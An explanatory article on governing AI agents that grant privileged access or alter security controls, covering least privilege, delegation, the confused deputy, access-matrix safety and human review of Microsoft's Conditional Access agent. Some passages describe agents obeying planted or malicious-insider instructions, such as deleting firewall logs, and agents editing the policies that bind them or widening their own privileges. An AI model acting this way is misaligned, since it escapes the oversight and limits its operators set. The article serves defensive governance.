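# Governing AI agents that can grant privileged access or alter security controls in enterprise IT

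## How companies control who may do what

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may use a system and what they may do in it. In a large company, staff log in, software checks their requests against a set of rules, and a few administrators can change those rules. Companies have begun to give some of this administrative work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by calling tools and other software as well as producing text. Some agents can create accounts, grant permissions or rewrite firewall rules, and companies are fitting them into access control systems designed for people and much simpler programs.

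### Identity, permission and privilege

*Authentication* checks that a requester is the person or program it claims to be, using evidence such as a password, a fingerprint, a code from a phone or a cryptographic key. *Authorization* determines what that requester may do. A payroll clerk and a database engineer can log in the same way but have different permissions.

Most companies set permissions by group and role rather than person by person. A *group* might be everyone in the finance department, and a *role* is a bundle of permissions that goes with a job. Companies may also write rules about *attributes*, which are facts about the requester, the device or the moment. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes among these the software versions on the requesting device, its network location, the time of the request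 and previously observed behaviour. For example, a rule could let payroll clerks open salary records only from a company laptop with current security updates.

Permissions accumulate over time. For example, one group may sit inside another, the outer group may still carry a role assigned for a finished project, and a few people may have exceptions. An identity's *effective permission* is what it can do once groups, roles, inheritance and exceptions are combined, and it may not appear in any single list.

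*Privileged access* is permission to administer systems, accounts or protections. An ordinary user of a customer database can read and edit records, while an administrator may also be able to delete whole tables, create users and switch off the audit log. The audit log is a *security control*, which means a technical protection. Other examples are login rules, firewall rules and endpoint protection (software that watches a laptop or server for malicious programs). Privileged access can therefore include the power to change or switch off the controls that would stop or record its misuse.

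The right to grant permissions needs particular care. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, shows why with an imaginary user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get access to a file, one must check whether his name is on the file's access list, whether he may edit that list, whether he may change who may edit it, and so on upwards. An identity that can grant permissions to itself effectively has all the permissions it can grant. The same care applies to any *access change*, meaning any act that alters who or what may do something: a grant, a removal, a change to a security control or a change to the network's internal borders.

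*Network segmentation* divides a network into parts and limits which parts may communicate. For example, it can block a laptop at the reception desk from connecting to the payroll server, no matter who is using the laptop. Companies adopted segmentation because defending only the network's outer perimeter had worked poorly. NIST observes that once attackers breach the perimeter, nothing hinders their movement from machine to machine inside. Micro-segmentation, the finest-grained version, puts each resource or small group of related resources on its own segment behind its own gateway.

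### One request, from laptop to database

A *policy check* determines whether a stated rule permits a requested action. An *enforcement point* is the place in a system that allows or blocks the action. The two can be on different machines, as in a typical request that NIST describes.

An employee wants to open the human resources database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to a software service called the policy administrator, which passes it to a second service, the policy engine. The engine then performs the policy check by comparing the request with the company's rules. It can also use identity records, the condition of the laptop, recent activity logs and reports of current attacks.

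If the request is approved, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by issuing a key for this session only. The gateway is the enforcement point. The database communicates only with the gateway, so a laptop without a channel cannot reach the database. The connection closes when the work is finished, the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate when asked.

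Where a company enforces an access rule matters as much as what the rule permits. NIST compares the enforcement point to an airport checkpoint, where staff screen passengers once and everyone in the boarding area is then treated as trusted. Because a checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, NIST advises placing checks as close as possible to each resource and keeping the trusted area behind them small.

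Decades earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder had stated the general requirement, complete mediation, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. The requester must also be unable to alter the check. Their simplest example is a hardware register that limits which part of memory a program can reach. The register would protect nothing if any program could load it with arbitrary values, so only a supervisor program running in a privileged mode may load it. Company rules need the same protection, but they also have to be kept up to date, and rewriting them is part of an administrator's ordinary work.

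### Two hours as a database administrator

The principle of *least privilege* comes from the same tutorial. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They saw this mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or an error. It would also leave investigators with fewer programs to examine after a suspected misuse.

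For administrators, the principle also applies to how long they hold access. Suppose a database engineer needs full administrator rights for two hours a month. If the company gives her those rights permanently, she also has them for the other 700 or so hours, and anyone who steals her password during that time gets them too.

Many companies therefore use software that grants privileged roles for a limited period. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, for example, distinguishes between an *active* role, which the holder can use at once, and an *eligible* role, which the holder must first activate. Suppose the engineer has to repair a damaged table in the customer database, and an administrator has already made her eligible for the database administrator role on that database alone. The two hours would then go as follows.

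1. **Request.** She asks to activate the role, chooses a duration of two hours (the company has set a maximum), types in her reason and confirms her identity with a second factor, such as a code from her phone.
2. **Approval.** A designated approver receives an email, reads the reason and agrees. Approvers have 24 hours in Microsoft's system; after that the engineer must submit a new request.
3. **Grant.** The role becomes active.
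4. **Use.** She connects to the database. The policy check now finds an active administrator role, the enforcement point lets her commands through, and she repairs the table.
5. **Removal.** When the two hours are up the role becomes inactive again, without anybody having to remember to remove it.
6. **Log entry.** The request, her reason and the approval stay in the audit history. If the database keeps a log of its own, that log holds the commands she ran, and an investigator can lay the two records side by side.

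The length of the window is a compromise. UConn's *Managing "Just in Time" Microsoft Admin Roles via Privileged Identity Management (PIM)*, a guide for staff at the University of Connecticut, gives a limit of ten hours at a time. One request then covers a working day, but the role can stay active for that whole day.

Removing access can also do harm, because a company could lock itself out of its own controls. Microsoft's service guards against this by blocking the removal of the last active Global Administrator and the last active Privileged Role Administrator, the roles whose holders manage other administrators' assignments.

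### Credentials that last and credentials that lapse

A *credential* is whatever a person or program presents to authenticate. People often use a password, while programs often use an API key, a fixed string of characters sent with each request. After a successful login, many systems issue a *token*, a piece of data that the holder presents with later requests instead of logging in again. A token usually permits only certain actions and expires at a set time. The widely used OAuth 2.0 standard specifies how systems generate, protect and deliver such tokens.

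A credential can *expire* at a time fixed when it was issued, or be *revoked* before then because its holder has changed jobs or a thief has the key. Expiry is automatic, but revocation takes full effect only once every system that accepts the credential has received notice of it. Token lifetimes and stored results of earlier access checks can delay that.

A *standing credential* is a key, token or account that stays usable between tasks. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for AI agents, acknowledges that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. But an API key or ordinary "bearer" token does not prove who is presenting it, so anyone who obtains one can use it. The post adds that these keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. SC Media's commentary *Your AI agent can't be authenticated by a password reset email*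 puts the number of secrets exposed in public code on GitHub in 2025 at 29 million.

Temporary credentials limit the damage from theft because a stolen token is useless once it expires. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in what they permit and valid only for a named recipient. Some newer tokens also require the holder to prove possession of a matching cryptographic key, so a copied token will not work alone. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the end state as zero standing privilege, in which a machine identity holds no credentials or access rights between tasks, receives access for a specific task and loses it automatically when the task ends. Most companies are some way from this, and according to NIST, even two-hour just-in-time access is not yet in use everywhere.

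### How an agent gets its credentials

An agent typically consists of an AI model and the software around it. The model produces a request to use a tool, such as looking up an account or adding it to a group. The software sends the request to the target system and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. A single task may take many such rounds. If the target system applies complete mediation, it checks every call against its policy, and this check requires a credential that someone must have supplied. The credential determines whose permissions apply and whose name goes into the log. How far the agent may go by itself, from recommending a change to making it alone, is a separate decision.

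An AI agent at a company's IT service desk might add a contractor's account to the database administrators' group at 2:10 a.m., after a request from an employee named Maria. The log's record of this change depends on which of three arrangements the company chose.

The agent may use **Maria's own credentials**, because she gave it her password or because it runs on her laptop under her account. The log then records that Maria made the change, whether she typed the command herself or the agent misread an email and acted without her knowledge. NIST objects to this arrangement because it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular party carried out an act and cannot credibly deny it.

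Wing Security, which sells monitoring of agents, takes a more favorable view in an article for The Hacker News. It rates personal agents as the easiest kind to govern because they typically reach only what their user can reach and lose access when the user does. This is compatible with the earlier judgement, which concerns the record rather than the extent of possible damage. But the limit on damage is much less reassuring when the user is an administrator, who may be able to reach nearly everything.

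In the second arrangement, the agent uses **a shared service account**, which belongs to a piece of software and serves everyone who uses it. The log records that the service account made the change, and Maria's name may not appear at all. The account also needs enough permissions to handle every user's requests, so any user may obtain things through the agent that they could not obtain directly. In another article for The Hacker News, Wing Security gives the example of a new employee with deliberately narrow permissions who asked a marketing agent to analyse why customers were leaving. He received detailed records on specific customers that he had no right to open, although nobody had misconfigured anything. Wing Security does not name the company and has a product to sell, but the mechanism follows directly from how the account works. If the agent can grant privileges, a user could gain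 administrator rights in the same way.

The third possibility is to give the agent **its own identity** and record the person it is acting for. The log can then show that the service desk agent acted on behalf of Maria. This requires *delegation*, in which the agent presents a token that identifies it separately from the user and limits it to the part of her authority that she has passed on. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) aim to distinguish agent identities from human ones and to tie each logged action to the agent that took it.

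In October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating every agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also call for a record of the agent's actions that it cannot alter, which is important when the agent manages audit logs.

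Many organisations still do not give agents their own identities. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* reports that more than two-thirds of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance study could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity.

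Separate identities also leave some problems unsolved. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but has no provision for chains, in which Maria's agent passes part of the task to a second agent, which then passes part to a third. Audit logs can also be misleading even when the names in them are correct. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising guidance on agents in companies, describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit log. If an attacker had planted the instruction in the text of Maria's request, the entry for ten past two would still name the right agent and employee.

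## The difference between recommending a change and making it

The service desk agent that added a contractor to the database administrators' group at 2:10 a.m. could instead have sent Maria's request to a database engineer with a recommendation to accept or reject it. Both designs can use the same model and reasoning, but they differ in *authority level*, which is how far an agent may act on its own.

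### Four authority levels

At the lowest level, an agent *recommends* a change, and a person makes it using their own permissions. At the next level, the agent *prepares* the change by building what it needs, such as a finished firewall rule, but does not put it into effect. At the third level, the agent *carries out the change after approval* by a person. At the highest level, it *carries out the change alone*.

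| Authority level | Granting a privilege | Altering segmentation | Disabling a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Reports that the contractor seems to need the database administrator role | Suggests letting the reporting server connect to the payroll server | Suggests stopping endpoint protection on a server that it slows down |
| Prepare | Fills in the role assignment and leaves it inactive | Writes the firewall rule and saves it switched off | Writes the command and leaves it unsent |
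| Carry out after approval | Assigns the role once the database owner agrees | Activates the rule once a network engineer agrees | Stops the protection once the security team agrees |
| Carry out alone | Assigns the role | Activates the rule | Stops the protection |

The same level carries different risks in each column. A grant has a named beneficiary, so an administrator can at least ask the manager whether the contractor needs the role. A segmentation rule opens a path for every program on the machines it covers, including any that an intruder already controls. Disabling a control, particularly the audit log, can also remove the evidence of what happens next.

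Engineers in other fields use similar scales. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous systems among AI advisers in industrial plants. Poor evidence, abnormal conditions or site policy can narrow a system's authority while it is working, but the model cannot widen that authority by claiming a broader action is necessary.

### Microsoft's Conditional Access agent

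Authority levels apply to individual actions rather than whole agents, and Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent works at several levels at once. It looks for gaps and overlaps in *Conditional Access* policies, the login rules in Microsoft's identity service, Entra. One policy might require a second factor from all staff, and another might block outdated login methods. A gap could be a group of new employees whom no second-factor rule covers.

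According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, the agent runs every 24 hours, and an administrator can also start it manually. A preview feature adds a run whenever somebody edits an enforced policy, switches a policy on or creates one that is already on. The agent checks for such changes every five minutes, with a waiting period between these additional runs that Microsoft gives as four hours in one passage and six in another. Without the waiting period, the agent could trigger its own runs, because a policy it suggested also counts as a change once somebody switches it on.

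New installations give the agent its own identity, with eleven permissions. Ten only let it read data such as policies, group memberships and audit logs. The eleventh is Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO. Microsoft does not define "RO", but it presumably stands for *report-only*, a mode in which Entra checks each sign-in against a policy and logs the result without enforcing it. To create a policy, an ordinary application needs a broader permission, Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess.

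By default, the agent now creates no policies, even in report-only mode. It suggests a policy and explains its reasoning, and an administrator decides whether to create it. A company can change this setting to let the agent create report-only policies itself, so that it prepares policies as well as recommending them. Either way, an administrator must approve a new policy before it takes effect, and the agent doesn't change existing policies without an administrator's approval.

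A preview connection to ServiceNow, which companies use to track change requests, turns each suggestion into a change request that the agent can implement automatically once somebody approves it. None of the eleven permissions obviously covers switching on or editing a policy, and Microsoft does not specify whose authority the agent uses to make the change. A company would want to know this before relying on the list of permissions as a limit on what the agent can do.

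A policy that suddenly applies to everyone can lock out much of a company, so the agent can also plan a gradual rollout. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes a five-phase plan, available for report-only policies that target all users.

1. The agent chooses groups that already appear in Conditional Access policies and orders them from low to high expected impact. It considers their size, their sign-in activity and how they fared under earlier policies.
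2. An administrator reviews the plan, edits it if necessary and accepts it.
3. The agent creates a duplicate of the policy that covers only the first phase's groups, and Entra enforces the duplicate. The original stays in report-only mode for all users and continues to collect data.
4. The administrator presses a button to start each later phase, which adds more groups to the enforced duplicate.
5. If the success rate of sign-ins falls below 90%, the rollout stops and the duplicate goes back to report-only mode.

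Nobody approves the last step, so the agent changes access on its own. Microsoft chose to loosen protection here so that employees can keep working, which is reasonable for a policy less than a week old. But a policy that blocks intruders also produces failed sign-ins, and Microsoft does not explain how the agent would distinguish these from the failed sign-ins of locked-out employees.

Microsoft has changed these boundaries more than once. An earlier version of its *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* describes the agent as running under the identity of the user who enabled it. Microsoft warned against enabling it from an account that needed temporary role activation, because the agent could fail once the role expired. In effect, the agent needed a user with standing privileges, which temporary roles are supposed to make unnecessary.

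The agent also used to create report-only policies automatically. In August 2025, *What's New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?* (Prakash, 2025) announced an option to require review first, and Microsoft has since made that the default. In an earlier version of the rollout, customers used a slider to set the number of days between phases, but an administrator now starts each phase by hand. Meanwhile, the agent has more occasions to act because it also runs after policy changes. A company that classified this agent a year ago may well have the wrong authority level on file.

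### One setting between a draft and a rule

According to Microsoft's programming reference, every Conditional Access policy has a *state* field, which can be set to enabled, disabled or enabledForReportingButNotEnforced. Two policies can have the same users, conditions and requirements and differ only in this field. Administrators see the difference on screen as a switch set to Report-only or On.

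Preparing a policy is therefore nearly all of the work, and enforcing it is technically trivial. An agent's permissions determine whether it can only prepare policies or also enforce them. A program with permission to update policies can set them to enforced, report-only or disabled, so it can also turn off a policy that protects the company. If the agent's "RO" permission works as its name suggests, the agent could write an entire policy, but Entra would refuse to let it create that policy in the enforced state. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave policies in report-only mode would not guarantee this, because the model might not follow it.

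Report-only mode can still affect users. Microsoft warns that a report-only policy requiring a compliant device can repeatedly prompt users of Macs, iPhones and Android phones to select a certificate.

### Errors that take effect before anyone reads them

Suppose the agent writes a policy that requires a second factor from everyone but fails to exempt the company's "break-glass" accounts, which are emergency accounts for when normal logins fail. If the agent only recommends the policy, the mistake stays in a list until an administrator notices it. In report-only mode, Entra just records in the sign-in log that the policy would have required a further step from the user. Once Entra enforces the policy, the mistake could lock out the people who would fix it.

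Errors that grant too much access are harder to notice, because a contractor who gains it has no reason to call the service desk, while an employee who loses access will call within minutes. Restoring the old policy later does not undo the exposure of records the contractor has already read.

Following the rules does not remove this risk. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) imagines a system that proposes to disable a user's account immediately. The system has repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known malicious patterns and a high confidence score, and company policy permits the action. But nobody has checked whether the signals come from a compromised device or from people coordinating false reports. Lavi would not allow the action without that check, however high the confidence score, and would have the system escalate the case or ask for more information.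 The case is hypothetical, and Lavi leaves open how to choose the conditions an action must meet. Still, it shows why a pause is useful even when the action would pass a policy check, because a person may know something that the rule does not cover.

### A grant changes later checks

An agent that sends payments or changes access can make a mistake before anyone reviews its work. Access changes pose an additional problem because they alter the evidence that later policy checks use.

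*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gives a precise way to describe changes to access rights. Its *access matrix* P has a row for every *subject* (anything that can act, such as a user or program) and a column for every *object* (anything a subject can act on, including subjects themselves). The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o. A *command* checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of operations, such as entering a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject or object. In the paper's example, a process called Sam creates two files, then gives another process, Joe, the right to execute one and read the other.

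Reading a file that an agent already has the right to read does not change the access matrix, so the next check gives the same result. Granting a new right adds it to a cell in the matrix, and any command that tests that cell may then succeed where it would have failed.

Consider a small company with three groups, called Onboarding, Helpdesk and Database Admins, and a payroll file. The matrix starts with four entries:

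- P[agent, Onboarding] contains *member*.
- P[Onboarding, Helpdesk] contains *manage*.
- P[Helpdesk, Database Admins] contains *manage*, left over from an old migration.
- P[Database Admins, payroll] contains *read*.

Suppose a contractor has no rights in the access matrix, and the system allows two commands. One lets members of a group add anyone to a second group that the first group manages. The other lets members of a group obtain that group's right to read a file. Three steps are then enough to give the contractor read access to the payroll file.

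1. **The agent adds the contractor to Helpdesk.** The check passes because the agent is a member of Onboarding, which manages Helpdesk. P[contractor, Helpdesk] now contains *member*.
2. **The contractor adds himself to Database Admins.** The check passes because he is a member of Helpdesk, which manages Database Admins. P[contractor, Database Admins] now contains *member*.
3. **The contractor opens the payroll file.** The check passes because he is a member of Database Admins, which may read it. P[contractor, payroll] now contains *read*.

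Before the first step, the second and third checks would have refused him. Nobody changed a rule, and every check worked correctly. The agent made only the first change, which looks like routine onboarding.

To catch such a mistake, a company has to check both whether a rule permits a grant and what the grant makes possible. Harrison and colleagues call a starting matrix *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Almost any useful system would fail this test, because owners can usually pass on rights to their own files. They therefore suggest entering the proposed grant in the matrix, deleting the granter and any other "reliable" subjects trusted not to pass the right on, and then testing whether the matrix is unsafe.

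In the example, one would add the contractor's Helpdesk membership to the matrix and delete the agent from it. The contractor can take the remaining two steps by himself, so the matrix is unsafe for *read*. Without that membership, nobody left in the matrix belongs to any group, so neither command can run and the matrix is safe. The test would have flagged the grant at the first step.

A program can easily run this test on the example. With five subjects, six objects and three rights, the matrix has 90 possible entries. Each command adds one entry and removes none, so the program can apply the commands until nothing new appears, after at most 90 additions. But this approach does not work for every system.

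| Protection system | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands of the kind described above | No |
| Commands that only add and never remove | No |
| Commands that each perform a single operation | Yes, but it is probably slow in the worst case if the commands are part of the question |
| Commands that never create a subject or object | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |
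| A particular system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The general case is *undecidable*: no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right the subject has over itself. Each command updates the matrix to match one step of the machine. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for all machines.

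The other entries in the table come partly from later work. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a lecture on the result, includes the case where commands only add. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof for single-operation commands and gave a corrected proof. The linear-time system appears in the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

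Sandhu (1992) judged in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that most policies of practical interest do not belong to an easy case. For example, according to an earlier version of the documentation for Microsoft's agent, an administrator who approves a suggestion to add users to a policy becomes the owner of a new group containing those users. One click therefore performs more than one operation, because it creates an object and enters a right over it. It also gives the approver lasting power over who belongs to the group.

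The result means that no checker can give the correct answer for every possible set of rules. Harrison and colleagues stress that one can still prove a particular matrix safe, or restrict the commands until the question becomes manageable. In practice, incomplete records of groups and exceptions are probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Both are reasons not to treat a passed check on a single grant as proof that the grant is harmless.

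### The confused deputy

The contractor in the example used permissions he had received. A requester can also cause damage without receiving any, by getting a program with more permissions to act for him. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

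The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own special permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy blames neither the customer nor the compiler's code. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission, a single new entry in the matrix that changed the outcome of later checks on the compiler's requests.

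The marketing agent that gave a new employee restricted customer records was a confused deputy, and the service desk agent could become one too. If the directory checks only whether the agent has permission to edit the database administrators' group, Maria's lack of permission has no effect. The agent is harder to secure than the compiler in one respect, because the compiler received a file name in a known place, while the agent has to infer from ordinary text what somebody wants and on whose authority.

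Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have. A delegated token limited to Maria's own authority is based on similar reasoning. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a blunter approach on a platform for scientific computing. Agents there run as the user, with the user's own credentials, so they cannot exceed the user's permissions. Approval controls cover actions that change the system's state.

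An agent that only recommends changes can also be confused, and it may disclose information the requester has no right to see. But it cannot overwrite the billing file, because it has no permission to write to it.

### Separation of duties

Long before they had AI agents, companies guarded against misplaced authority through *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's invoice cannot also approve the payment. For access changes, one party usually proposes the change and another approves it.

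Another Microsoft product, the Access Review Agent, separates recommendations from decisions. It helps reviewers decide whether colleagues still need their access. Microsoft says the agent saves its recommendations under its own identity, while the final decisions use the reviewer's identity. The older design of the Conditional Access agent separated the two less clearly. When the agent ran as the administrator who had enabled it, and she then approved its suggestion, both the suggestion and the approval used her identity.

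Using separate identities to recommend and make a change does not guarantee independent review, however. Microsoft assigns different roles for configuring the Conditional Access agent (Security Administrator) and for using it (Conditional Access Administrator), but a Security Administrator can also create policies directly. In a small IT department, one person could write the agent's instructions and then put its suggestions into force. The log would show both the agent's identity and that person's, even though nobody else had reviewed the change.

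### When people follow the advice

This weakness leads to a serious objection to the distinction. If administrators usually accept an agent's suggestions, a bad recommendation has the same result as a bad action. Microsoft makes acceptance easy, with buttons such as "Turn on policy" and "Apply suggestion". The administrator may also have less information than the agent. A change to Microsoft's documentation in *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026) covers suggestions based partly on Microsoft Defender threat alerts. An administrator without permission to open those alerts sees an explanation of them and can still act on the suggestion.

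Misra and colleagues argue that evaluators of AI advisers in industrial plants should judge the action an adviser proposes as well as its diagnosis. An adviser may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but still recommend a step that breaks procedure or relies on a faulty sensor. Their framework checks the proposed action even when the system has no power to carry it out. They do not measure how often operators follow bad advice, so their work supports checking recommendations but does not show that recommending is as dangerous as acting.

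The difference between recommending a change and making it depends on how many harmful recommendations the reviewer rejects. If an agent makes *n* harmful recommendations and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of them, (1 − *c*)*n* take effect. When an agent acts alone, *c* is zero. Approval fatigue can push *c* towards zero even with a human reviewer, but a careful reviewer can keep it well above that.

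The access matrix leads to a similar conclusion. Harrison and colleagues' test removes from the matrix any subject trusted not to pass on rights. An administrator who reads the agent's suggestions and refuses the bad ones may qualify for removal. An administrator who accepts every suggestion has to stay in the matrix, and the agent can then obtain any right she can grant.

The objection is therefore right about careless reviewers, but even they have some advantages over an agent acting alone. A recommendation leaves the matrix unchanged until somebody accepts it, so a second administrator can still catch the mistake. If the administrator makes the change under her own identity, her permissions also limit the damage, but they don't limit an agent that has broader permissions than any of its users.

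### Rules that bind the agent

People who accept that agents should make some access changes still disagree about how to govern those changes. Some would have a person review every change. Others would let an agent act within an *action envelope*, a class of actions that an accountable person has authorised in advance, with limits. A third group would have the changes made by a *broker*, a separate service that checks each request before acting on it. All three groups agree that an agent should not edit the rules that bind it. An agent that can edit those rules could remove the review requirement or widen its envelope. It could also grant itself a way around the broker, unless the company keeps the broker out of its reach.

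In Harrison and colleagues' matrix model, the commands are fixed and only the matrix can change. An agent that can rewrite policies can also change the commands, so any proof that the system is safe holds only until the next edit. There are already reported cases of agents changing security policies.

Companies can find it hard to tell which policies bind an agent. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent also suggests policies for agent identities, including one that blocks risky agents from signing in, so some of its suggestions could apply to agents like itself. Policies for people can also bind agents. According to *Conditional Access*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, policies aimed at agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the check then applies to the user. To stop such an agent from loosening its own limits, a company must also prevent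 it from changing the policies that cover its user.

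## The case for reviewing every change

Under the strictest of the three views, an access change takes effect only after a person accountable for the result approves it. The agent can still do all the preparation. People can hold this view even if they think the agent knows more about security than the approver.

### Sound advice at the wrong moment

Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at the AI computing company Cerebras Systems, told SC Media that an agent may correctly spot an anomaly but lack the context to understand what would happen if it acted. Even a sound fix often has to wait while engineers work out what depends on the affected system and in what order to make the changes. Otherwise, the fix can cause more disruption than the original problem.

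Suppose an old migration left the Helpdesk group with the right to manage Database Admins, and the payroll team relies on the helpdesk to add a temporary account to Database Admins at the end of each month. An agent that recommends removing this right is correct, but if it removes the right on the 30th, staff will be paid late. A database engineer would know to wait three days and set up another way for payroll to get access before removing it.

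Giving the agent more context, such as the payroll calendar, would make it safer to leave unsupervised but would also increase what an attacker could reach through it. Bansal acknowledges that agents become more useful as they learn more about a company's data and workflows, but warns against granting broad access for that reason. Some of the context isn't recorded in any file, such as a manager's knowledge that the contractor is leaving on Friday.

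The argument supports review by someone who has the missing context, which an administrator on night duty may lack. This is a reason to send each request to the owner of the affected system, even though that is slower than a central queue.

### Who answers for the change

If the database owner approves the contractor's role, the log contains the name of a person who can explain the decision. An agent cannot be disciplined or sued, and its supplier is unlikely to accept the blame. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells network segmentation, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that regulators and courts hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible for its actions. Within the organisation, Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the agent's use accountable for the outcome, and the head of information security accountable for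 the agent's permissions and how quickly staff can stop it.

That arrangement names an owner for the agent, while per-change review names an owner for each decision. Financial regulators mostly require the first kind. Nandakumara says that the UK's senior managers regime and Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. Neither country needed a special AI rule for this. In the UK, senior managers can face sanctions if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA runs with the markets regulator ASIC, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to name executives responsible for particular areas, including information technology. Those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their areas.

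Neither regime requires the named executive to approve individual access changes. A bank could try to show reasonable steps through a record of careful approvals or well-chosen limits on what the agent may do alone. The regimes therefore support clear ownership but do not determine which of the three views a bank should adopt.

Naming an approver for each change can also be unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over it. An approver who sees only one line of text and a button is in that position. The accountability argument works only if the approver has enough information and time to refuse a change.

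### Stopping a change before it happens

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants every company to have an "emergency brake" on its AI models, so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents in which AI agents need to be stopped.

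Being able to stop an agent midway helps most with long tasks. Adding a contractor to a group takes less than a second, so nobody could interrupt it. Prior approval avoids this problem because the agent can't make the change until a person approves it. It also makes the process *fail closed*, meaning that the system refuses an action if the check can't be completed. If the approver is asleep, the contractor waits until morning. This delay matters little for most grants, but it can matter a lot when the change would cut off an intruder.

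### Who holds this view

Government cybersecurity agencies come closest to making this case. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that grants administrator rights, even with a reviewer.

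For organisations that go further, the agencies recommend mandatory human approval at decision-making steps, live monitoring with the option to interrupt, and ways to reverse actions. Several agents should agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. Agents should never modify their own privileges.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A reviewer who saw the two actions listed separately would have good reason to ask why a patch requires deleting logs.

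Even these agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages as operators learn its limits, rather than having a person approve everything forever. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", which would cover most privileged access but perhaps not a new employee's calendar permissions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either a *human in the loop*, who takes part in decisions, or a *human on the loop*, who supervises the system and can intervene. The agencies conclude their joint guidance by putting reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until standards mature, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

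Microsoft's language about human control makes its position sound closer to per-change review than it is. In September 2026, its AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its authorised scope, use only the access a task requires, and stop work when its authorisation expires. It may not escalate its access or hide its actions from auditors. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

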